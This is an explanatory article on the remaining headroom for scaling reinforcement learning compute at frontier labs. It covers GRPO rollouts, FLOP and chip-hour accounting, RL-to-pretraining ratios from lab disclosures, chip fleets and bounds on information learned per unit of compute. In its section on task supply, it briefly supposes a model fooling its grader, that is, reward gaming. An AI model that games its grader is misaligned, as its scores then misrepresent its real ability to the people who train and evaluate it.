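# How far reinforcement learning compute can still be scaled at frontier AI labs, and whether scaling it could bring fast capability gains

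## What reinforcement learning compute is and what headroom means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek set in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of existing text, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

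For years, the second stage of training used only a small share of the compute. Pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models. Then, in late 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that RL could turn an existing model into one that reasons at length and scores far better in mathematics and science. If a small amount of RL could do that, a lab might multiply the amount at little expense and gain new capability quickly. How much room remains for this depends on what counts as RL compute and which limit on scaling is meant.

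RL is one part of post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists two others: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and preference fine-tuning, which uses human judgements of the model's output. The RL that labs have scaled up since o1 relies mostly on verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute.

### One step of reinforcement learning

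DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives unusually full details of one large run, the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions, mostly from mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, so a step contained 512 rollouts (complete attempts, including the reasoning). A program scored each rollout by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against test cases, and it gave a further score for following the required format.

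A correct answer to an easy question should change the model less than a correct answer to a hard one. The algorithm therefore compares each score with the others for the same question. DeepSeek had introduced this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If s is the score, the "advantage" of rollout i is

A_i = (s_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

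Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts reach a correct answer and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be +3.87. The optimiser then raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

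An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, about the same size as the model, that is trained alongside it to predict the score. GRPO saves compute by doing without this network. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) expected the big labs to keep using their own variants of PPO, so compute estimates based on DeepSeek's recipe may not apply exactly to those labs.

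Under this formula, if all 16 rollouts succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The lab has then used compute on 16 rollouts whose scores give the model nothing to learn from. A task is therefore useful only if the current model solves it in some attempts but not all.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. It went through the question set 1.6 times, so the set had roughly 208,000 questions. Its average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

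The environment is the task together with its software and grader. For a mathematics problem, it is little more than an answer checker. For a model working as an agent, it may be a whole computer with files, a browser and a test suite, and one rollout can involve many rounds of action and response.

### Counting the compute

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A forward pass, in which the model reads a token and computes its predictions, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about 4. Hence:

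pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The formula counts only active parameters because many current models use only some of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3e24 FLOP.

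In RL the model must first write the text it will train on. Writing a token takes a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6:

RL compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × tokens per rollout × rollouts per task × tasks per step × steps.

The figure of 8 FLOP is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also arrives at 8, but it counts 4 FLOP for generating the rollout and 4 for the backward pass. Generation takes 4 because V3's attention mechanism roughly doubles the compute needed at the lengths involved. A rollout that the lab discards uses only the generation compute. Each additional update on the same rollouts adds about 6 FLOP. If another model grades the rollouts, its compute is extra, and standard counts usually leave it out.

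A lab can multiply RL compute by raising any factor in that product, so two labs that each report a tenfold increase could have done quite different things. Increasing the number of tasks requires someone to make new ones, but running more or longer rollouts on existing tasks does not. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers, to 65,536 tokens, late in the run. The experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used additional compute for more passes over the same 53,000 or so mathematics problems.

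### FLOP and chip-hours

By the formula above, generating the rollouts accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic in RL, but it takes up much more of the time. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured generation at 50 to 76% of the time in each training step, depending on the workload, and *BatchGen* (2026) gives a range of 60 to 80%. If generation does 25% of the arithmetic in 70% of the time on the same chips, they calculate during generation at about a seventh of the speed they reach in the rest of the step.

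Part of the reason is that a model generates tokens one at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and a cache of earlier computations from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the speed of this fetching as the main constraint. Training on a finished text avoids the problem because all the tokens are already known, so the chip can process them in parallel. *EfficientRollout* (2026) draws the same contrast.

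The other part is waiting for the slowest rollouts. Rollouts vary in length. In one of Gholipour and colleagues' workloads, the median answer had 77 tokens, while the longest 1% had at least 2,664. A synchronous step cannot end until its last rollout does, so chips that finish early sit idle. Across the workloads, the generating chips were idle for this reason 17 to 57% of the time. Many labs now let some chips generate while others train on slightly older rollouts. The training chips then don't have to wait, but in Gholipour and colleagues' tests the generating chips were idle more of the time, 27% compared with 17%. Agents add further delays, because a chip may have to wait for a web page to load or a test suite to run.

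RL therefore gets fewer FLOP out of an hour of chip time than pretraining does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL 5 to 20%, though its appendix uses 1 to 10% for RL. On the same hardware, the ratio of RL to pretraining chip-hours equals the ratio of their FLOP multiplied by pretraining's utilisation divided by RL's. With 25% utilisation for pretraining and 5% for RL, an RL run that uses a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining takes just as many chip-hours.

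R1-Zero shows how wide the gap can get between compute shares measured in chip-hours and in FLOP. DeepSeek put the run at 101,000 chip-hours, about 3.8% of the 2.66 million that Epoch AI calculates for V3's pretraining. Calculating the FLOP share requires guessing the average answer length. With 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.6e22 to 1.6e22 FLOP, or 0.2 to 0.5% of pretraining. A much higher figure, about 20%, has also circulated. It comes from an early Epoch AI estimate, made before DeepSeek had disclosed its batch size, which assumed 65,536 rollouts per step instead of the actual 512. The three percentages for this run therefore differ by up to a factor of 100.

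### The RL ratio and its arithmetic

The RL ratio, r, is a model's RL compute divided by its pretraining compute. Headroom is the factor by which a lab could still multiply RL compute before reaching a stated limit, so its size depends on which limit is meant. Overhang is headroom that a lab could use quickly, making capability rise faster than total compute grows. A lab can have headroom without an overhang, because the extra RL compute might not improve capability.

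What made a small r so interesting to forecasters is simple arithmetic. If pretraining costs 1, the whole of training costs 1 + r. Multiply the RL part by k and the total becomes 1 + kr. Total training compute has then grown by a factor of

(1 + kr) / (1 + r).

| RL ratio r | RL multiplied by k | Total training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.5 |
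| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

At r = 0.01, a lab can increase RL compute tenfold with 9% more total compute, and a hundredfold with slightly less than double the total. At r = 1, a tenfold increase requires five and a half times the original total. The formula works in FLOP or chip-hours, provided that r and the total use the same unit. Chip-hours are better for questions about what a lab can afford, since those are what it pays for.

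The larger RL compute already is relative to pretraining compute, the less it can outpace the growth of total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, puts that growth at about fourfold a year. If a lab holds pretraining compute constant and gives a whole year's increase to RL, it can multiply RL compute by 304 starting from r = 0.01 (RL compute at 1% of pretraining compute), by 19 from r = 0.2, and by 7 from r = 1. If the lab that started at r = 1 does the same the next year, its RL compute grows by a factor of 4.4, only slightly faster than the total.

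### Three limits

The limit people usually mention first is parity with pretraining, r = 1. Headroom to parity is 1/r, which is a factor of 100 at r = 0.01 and 5 at r = 0.2. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, roughly the pace from o1 to its successor o3, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, a lab starting at r = 0.01 reaches parity in about ten months.

But the method still works past parity (r = 1), and a lab can go beyond it if RL is the better use of the next chip. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Around parity, however, multiplying RL compute further starts to require multiplying the whole training budget by nearly as much.

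That budget is part of a larger one, since a lab also uses chips for experiments, for generating data and for models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. In principle, a lab that uses 10% of this compute for final runs could make them ten times larger without buying more chips, by moving the other 90% to them. If all the added chip-hours went to RL, RL compute would grow 910-fold from r = 0.01, 55-fold from r = 0.2 and 19-fold from r = 1, with r measured in chip-hours.

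No lab would do this, because it would mean ending the experiments that show which RL recipes work. Epoch AI raises the possibility that RL will keep needing a large amount of this research. Still, individual models do use less training compute than they could. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP in training. In the spring of 2025, Epoch AI already put the largest training runs above that level.

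The supply of tasks also limits scaling, and more chips do not directly relieve that limit. Each task needs a grader that the model cannot easily fool and a difficulty at which some rollouts succeed and others fail. As the model improves, tasks it now always solves stop producing any update, and the lab has to replace them with harder ones. Patel and AJ describe labs recruiting people with science doctorates to write questions that are hard enough.

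One rough estimate, from the discussion under Greenblatt's 2025 forum post *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, is that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that each task gets 100 to 1,000 rollouts. Each task would then use $10 to $1,000 of compute, and a billion dollars of RL would use 1 million to 100 million tasks. Labs would need fewer tasks if they reused them or if rollouts cost more, and another participant in the discussion thought higher rollout costs were more realistic. A lab can keep spending on the tasks it has, but it is unclear how soon repetition stops helping, so the supply of tasks limits useful compute more than total compute.

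### The overhang argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a well-known early version of the argument in January 2025. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

1. RL compute is small compared with pretraining and with what the lab could spend.
2. Labs can scale it up fast.
3. Performance keeps rising as they do.
4. The gains reach tasks that matter, beyond the exercises used in training.

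If all four hold, capability should for a while rise faster than the growth in total compute would suggest.

The first premise is a matter of measurement, and the evidence is labs' disclosures and outsiders' estimates. It is also the premise that will stop being true soonest, because scaling RL up makes it false. The second premise depends partly on chips and money. OpenAI's chart for o3 showed ten times the training compute of o1, most likely counting RL alone, and o3 came four months after o1. The second premise also depends on whether the industry can produce tasks and environments as fast as compute grows. The best evidence on that comes from reports by the companies that make and buy them.

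Evidence on the third premise includes theoretical calculations, which compare how much a model can learn from one score at the end of a long rollout with what it learns from text, where every token provides a training signal. It also includes controlled experiments that vary RL compute and hold the rest fixed. The gains from further scaling depend heavily on the shape of the resulting curve. OpenAI's published charts looked roughly logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in RL compute adding a similar number of points. On such a curve, the remaining gain depends on how many tenfold increases are left. There are two between r = 0.01 and parity (r = 1), but only 0.7 between r = 0.2 and parity. Khatri and colleagues instead fitted an S-shaped curve to their runs, on which gains speed up, then slow down as performance approaches a ceiling for the given model and training data. Once such a curve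 flattens, the remaining headroom is worth little unless the lab changes the tasks, the method or the model.

The third and most striking kind of support for the premise comes from released models. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the difference to RL. The comparison isolates the effect of RL less well than an experiment would, because reasoning models like o3 also use more inference compute, thinking for longer before they answer.

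The experiments relevant to the fourth premise either train a model on one kind of task and test it on another, or test whether RL creates abilities that the pretrained model lacked. The premise can hold in two ways. A lab may train directly on useful work, and then the main worry is the supply of realistic tasks. Or it may train on something plentiful and easy to grade, such as competition programming, and rely on transfer. Epoch AI considered it highly uncertain how well the training would carry over to fields less clear-cut than mathematics and code.

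Greenblatt objects to the conclusion. AI progress has long come from a succession of advances, many of which seemed to insiders large enough to break the trend but together produced it. On this view, the trend already includes the gains from better environments and more RL, and progress would have slowed without them. One can accept all four premises and still expect no acceleration, if gains from RL merely replace gains that labs used to get elsewhere. The only way to settle this is to compare the pace of progress before and after labs scaled up RL.

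## What is known about how much compute labs spend on reinforcement learning

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the amount spent on RL was "small for all players". Since then two companies have reported RL on the scale of pretraining, while Anthropic has disclosed only an upper limit on pretraining and RL combined. Labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The public evidence therefore consists of a few statements by labs and some outside estimates, often in different units.

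| Date | Model | RL compute | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6e23 FLOP, about 20% of pretraining | Outsider (Epoch AI); DeepSeek's later data rule it out |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 10 times that of o1 | Lab's chart, as Epoch AI reads it |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 chip-hours; about 1e23 FLOP, under 1% of pretraining | Chip-hours from the lab, FLOP from Epoch AI |
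| April 2025 | Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 1e20 FLOP, under 0.01% of pretraining | Outsider (Epoch AI), from the lab's settings |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | About the scale of pretraining | Lab |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 chip-hours, about 3.8% of pretraining | Lab (chip-hours for both stages) |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training: over 10% of pretraining cost | Lab |
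| February 2026 | Cursor's Composer 1.5 | More than the base model's pretraining | Lab |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Unknown part of a total of about 9.4e26 FLOP | Outsider (Epoch AI) |
| December 2026 | Most Claude models released in 2026 | Unknown part of a total under 1e26 FLOP | Lab |

### DeepSeek-R1 and the other models of early 2025

The 20% figure for DeepSeek-R1 began with Ege Erdil, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter. Erdil estimated that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. Its base, DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters, and RL takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, so

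2 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 5.9e23 FLOP.

Epoch AI rounds the RL compute to 6e23 FLOP and estimates that it cost about $1 million. Pretraining took 3.3e24 FLOP, so RL used about 18% as much compute as pretraining.

DeepSeek's later figures rule out the estimate. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have had to average about 376,000 tokens to reach 2 trillion, but DeepSeek capped each one at 65,536. Even if every rollout had hit that limit, the run would have generated 0.35 trillion tokens and used 1e23 FLOP, or 3% of pretraining compute. With more typical answer lengths, it would have used between 0.2 and 0.5%. DeepSeek then did a second RL run to make R1, which took another 41,000 chip-hours. Together, the two runs used 5.3% as many chip-hours as pretraining.

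The correction also affects estimates for OpenAI's models, because Epoch AI used R1 as a stand-in for o1, which had very similar benchmark scores but about which almost nothing was public. If o1 had also used 6e23 FLOP of RL, o3 would have used ten times as much, or 6e24. Replacing the old figure with R1-Zero's likely 1e22 puts o3 near 1e23, though Epoch AI warned that o1 was probably a bigger model than R1 and so needed more compute to train on each token. Epoch AI also argued that o1 and o3 could not be many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, then above 1e26 FLOP, because two less advanced labs had already passed 1e23. One of its two examples was R1, which no longer supports that argument. RL compute therefore probably had more room to grow in early 2025 than Epoch AI assumed when it forecast how soon that growth would slow.

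The RL compute estimate for the other example, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, depends on an uncertain assumption about how fast the chips ran. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia reached 30% of that speed, which gives 1.5e23 FLOP. At 5 to 10%, which may be more typical of RL, the estimate would be 2.5e22 to 5e22 FLOP. Meta used 4e25 FLOP to pretrain the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B, so RL took less than 0.4% as much compute as pretraining in either case.

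Microsoft's RL run for Phi-4-reasoning was very small, with 90 steps of 64 problems each and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI estimates that the run generated 460 million tokens, assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that is about 4e19 FLOP.

Both models scored well for so little RL, but before the RL stage, Nvidia had trained its model on reasoning generated by R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning generated by o3-mini. A good score after a small RL run can therefore depend on a large RL run at another lab.

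Amodei's essay said that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 3e24 FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that price, $1 million buys 5e23 FLOP, and hundreds of millions of dollars buy roughly 1e26.

### Ratios near and above one

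xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first large lab to report parity. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run RL at the scale of pretraining on its cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times the RL compute it had used before. Read literally, that is a ratio of about 1, only seven months after OpenAI released the full version of o1.

xAI gave no FLOP count, though, and a comparison of this kind may well be in chip-hours. At the utilisation rates of the earlier example, 25% for pretraining and 5% for RL, Grok 4's ratio in FLOP would then be only 0.2.

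DeepSeek was more cautious, with a post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 of more than 10% of the pretraining cost, according to its December 2025 paper. That is roughly double the 5.3% of chip-hours for R1 a year earlier, though part of the increase may come from post-training other than RL. At the same utilisation rates, 10% of the pretraining cost is about 2% of the pretraining FLOP.

Cursor's Composer 1.5 shows how fast a company can raise a low ratio of RL to pretraining compute. Its post-training used more compute than its base model's pretraining. Cursor said in February 2026 that it had scaled RL twentyfold on the same base model it had used for Composer 1, released in October 2025. If post-training only just exceeded pretraining, and nearly all of it was RL, then Cursor went from about 5% of pretraining compute to parity in under four months. However, Cursor did not publish the amount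 of pretraining, and a high ratio takes little compute to reach when the base model had little pretraining. RL equal to all of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would still be only a thirtieth of 1e26 FLOP.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it spends on RL. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and expected GPT-6 to reverse this decline. GPT-6 apparently did, since Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, gives GPT-6 Astra the highest estimate of any model, about 9.4e26 FLOP. No public source splits that total between RL and the other training stages. If RL used 0.2 times as much compute as the rest of training, it would account for about 1.6e26 FLOP. If it used an equal amount, it would account for about 4.7e26.

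### Anthropic's limit of 1e26 FLOP

Either of those amounts is more than Anthropic used to train most of its recent models in full. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports this along with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article published the same day by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, so total training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

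The disclosed total probably includes RL, and the disclosure is useful here only if it does. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed this in a follow-up on X. The legal context also supports this reading. McCandlish was discussing whether 1e26 FLOP is a sensible threshold for regulation, and California's SB 53, the law that uses that threshold, counts later fine-tuning and RL towards the total.

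McCandlish did not list the models. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commentator who estimates the size of frontier models from hardware and prices, guessed in a reply to backslashN that the statement probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. On his reading, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, and so probably could Opus 5.5. Nesov uses 3e26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5.0. If he is right, "most Claude models" excludes the strongest ones, which are the most likely to have had a large RL run.

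For the models it does cover, McCandlish's statement only limits the sum of pretraining and RL compute to less than 1e26 FLOP, so the ratio of RL to pretraining compute could vary widely. The ratio would be below about 0.11 for a model with 9e25 FLOP of pretraining, but it could be anything up to 1 with 5e25, or up to 9 with 1e25.

An independent estimate of P would narrow this down, but Nesov chose the revised estimate to fit under the limit. Nesov had earlier put the pretraining of the Opus 4 models at 3e26 FLOP, and after the disclosure considered a value four times lower, 7.5e25. That would leave at most 2.5e25 FLOP for RL, a third as much as pretraining. A small pretraining run with heavy RL would have fit under the limit just as well.

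RL can be expensive even at a low FLOP total. At 5% of an H100's peak speed, 1e26 FLOP takes about 560 million chip-hours, or $1.1 billion at $2 an hour. At pretraining's 25%, the same compute costs about $220 million. Even 2.5e25 FLOP of RL would cost about $280 million, so Anthropic could be within its stated limit and still be spending as much on RL as Amodei predicted. That would be a large increase since early 2025. In a March 2025 correction, which Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog, Anthropic stated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 1e26 FLOP and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

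### Problems in counting RL compute

The most serious gap in these figures comes from distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another, because they leave out the compute used to train the other model. The RL used to train R1 contributed to Llama-Nemotron Ultra, but Nvidia's 140,000 hours don't include it. The same can happen within a single company. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 might get some of its ability from distillation from the base model of Mythos 5. If so, a total below 1e26 FLOP for Opus 4.8 leaves out much of the compute behind its ability.

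Labs can also classify the compute spent on synthetic data in different ways. A lab may run a large model to write practice problems and worked solutions, then discard most of them. This uses compute much as RL rollouts do, but the lab can count it as pretraining data, post-training or general research. Training stages also overlap. Epoch AI describes reasoning training as a pipeline of several stages that mixes supervised fine-tuning with RL. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that if regulators limited pretraining, labs could move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. This would raise a lab's RL ratio even if the amount of RL stayed the same.

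The ratio of RL to pretraining compute is harder to interpret when a lab trains several models from one base. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and the lab releases four models, each after an RL run that uses 20. If every run starts from the base, each model has a ratio of 0.2, but the lab has used 80 units on RL in total. If each run continues from the last, the fourth model has a ratio of 0.8. Labs seem to reuse base models often. Cursor did so openly, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5, released two months apart, have the same pretraining loss, 0.250, as one would expect if they shared a base.

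Failed and exploratory runs are missing as well. When Epoch AI estimates the cost of a released model, it counts the run that produced the model but not the trial runs made to prepare for that run.

Nearly all of these omissions understate RL compute, so labs probably use a good deal more compute for RL than the published ratios imply. Some of the compute that looks available for a bigger RL run is already used for RL in another form.

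### How labs divide their chips

How much larger an RL run could get depends on how a lab uses the rest of its chips. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, as reported by AIgazine, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, with $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and development. Of that $5 billion, the final training run of GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, and the final runs of all other released models cost $80 million in total. Epoch AI counted models released up to March 2025, which includes o1, so the $80 million would have to cover o1's RL. The other $4.5 billion went to basic research, experiments and models that OpenAI never released.

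By 2025, serving users had become a larger part of compute spending. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about half went to research. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, most of it on research and training.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since given Anthropic's own breakdown of its compute. Anthropic surveyed one week in July 2026 and found that safety research took 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, according to a Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). For research led by AI systems, the share was 12%. The headline figures do not separate RL from pretraining, though Anthropic could presumably do so, given how finely it already sorts its compute.

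Epoch AI also estimates how many chips each lab had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak speed). The last two columns below show what half of each lab's chips could do in 90 days, at 1e15 FLOP per second per H100 equivalent. Half is roughly the share OpenAI uses for research, but it is an assumption for the other labs.

| Lab | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | FLOP in 90 days at 5% of peak speed (RL) | FLOP in 90 days at 25% (pretraining) |
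|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 3.4e26 | 1.7e27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.1e26 | 1.5e27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 2.3e26 | 1.2e27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 1.9e26 | 1.0e27 |

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic start from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed its own figure of 1.9 gigawatts, while Anthropic's figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab, and it describes the Meta estimate as rough.

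These fleets have grown since. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's compute spending at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, more than in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. If the fleets grew in proportion to spending, then by August 2026 Anthropic's was about 2.4 times as large as at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's was twice as large. Half of Anthropic's fleet could then deliver 5.5e26 FLOP of RL in 90 days, and half of OpenAI's could deliver 6.8e26.

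### How much headroom is left

Labs have used up most of the room to scale RL before it takes as many chip-hours as pretraining. Grok 4 may have reached that point by July 2025, Composer 1.5 had passed it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was at most a factor of ten below it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have more chips than DeepSeek and began scaling RL early, so it would be surprising if their RL still used only a few per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining. A reasonable guess for the leading models of late 2026 is a ratio of RL to pretraining chip-hours between 0.1 and 1, which would let RL grow by a factor of one to ten before reaching parity. For DeepSeek-R1, that factor was about 19. In FLOP, the same guess gives a ratio of 0.02 to 0.2 and a factor of 5 to 50, but reaching parity in FLOP would take several times as many chip-hours for RL as for pretraining, unless the lab made RL more efficient.

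The room to scale up RL within a lab's research budget varies more between labs. The table compares 90 days of RL on the August 2026 fleets with the RL compute a recent model might have used.

| Model and assumed RL compute | Factor if all research chips do RL for 90 days | Factor if a quarter of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude model under the limit, 2.5e25 FLOP | 22 | 5.5 |
| Claude model under the limit, 5e25 FLOP | 11 | 2.7 |
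| GPT-6 Astra at an RL ratio of 0.2, 1.6e26 FLOP | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra at an RL ratio of 1, 4.7e26 FLOP | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A quarter is already a generous share, since final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. On these numbers, Anthropic could increase RL compute to about three to five times that of a typical 2026 model within a few months, while OpenAI could hardly increase Astra's without a longer run or new chips. These estimates are proportional to the assumed 5% utilisation. A lab that reached 20% could do four times as much RL on the same chips, so engineering that keeps RL chips busy may add as much RL compute as a year of buying hardware.

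Labs' total compute budgets are also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10 to 15%, so they can still get more chips by outbidding other users. With budgets growing threefold to fourfold a year, a lab that keeps RL's share constant can increase its RL compute at the same rate. That is much slower than the tenfold jump from o1 to o3 in four months.

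Anthropic had the chips for bigger runs but mostly did not make them. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run, but would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. On that view, an additional chip is often more useful for experiments than for a longer final run. Yet Kaplan also expects that a limit that applied only to pretraining would push labs towards small base models with very intense RL, which makes sense only if RL can be scaled well beyond its present level and still improve models.

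## Calculations of how much a model learns per unit of compute

Extra RL compute may be worth little because the model seems to learn very little from it. In pretraining, the model gets a signal from every token, while in RL with a pass-or-fail grader, it may write a million tokens before it gets one score. Toby Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimated that an hour of RL gives a model only between a thousandth and a millionth as much information to learn from as an hour of pretraining.

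### Deriving the bound

The argument measures information in bits. Learning that something with probability p has happened gives log2(1/p) bits, so a surprising result carries more information than an expected one. A rollout that succeeds with probability p gives log2(1/p) bits if it passes and log2(1/(1 − p)) if it fails. The average is

H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p)).

This is at most 1 bit, at p = 0.5. It falls to 0.08 bits at p = 0.01 and 0.011 bits at p = 0.001, because the model almost always fails, so learning that it failed adds little information.

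Ord estimates that each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. The calculation starts with the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits because some tokens are much more common than others, and then to about 3 because a model already trained on trillions of tokens can predict most of the remaining information from context.

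The compute formulas from earlier give about 8e11 FLOP per token for RL on a model with 100 billion active parameters, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes 8e15 FLOP and one of a million tokens takes 8e17 FLOP.

| Chance of success p | Bits per rollout, at most | FLOP per bit, 10,000 tokens | FLOP per bit, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 8e15 | 8e17 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1e17 | 1e19 |
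| 0.001 | 0.011 | 7e17 | 7e19 |

Pretraining the same model takes 6e11 FLOP per token, or 2e11 per bit. Even at the ideal success rate, RL therefore takes 40,000 times as much compute per bit with the shorter rollouts and 4 million times as much with the longer ones. The ratios are even higher in chip-hours, because chips run more slowly while generating rollouts.

Both lengths are realistic. Ord notes that the first DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. The million-token figure is Ord's guess for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, on which o3 succeeded half the time.

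Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host (and not the Patel of Patel and AJ), made the success rate central in a late-2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel's formula is

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

Long rollouts reduce the first factor, and a low success rate reduces the second. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Seeing the right token gives it 16.6 bits. If it instead guesses and learns only whether the guess was right, it gains 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less, even though the rollout is only one token long. Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the success rate should take about the same amount of compute. Going from a success rate of 1 in 100,000 to certainty takes five such improvements, and a pass-or-fail score can give more than half a bit only during the last one.

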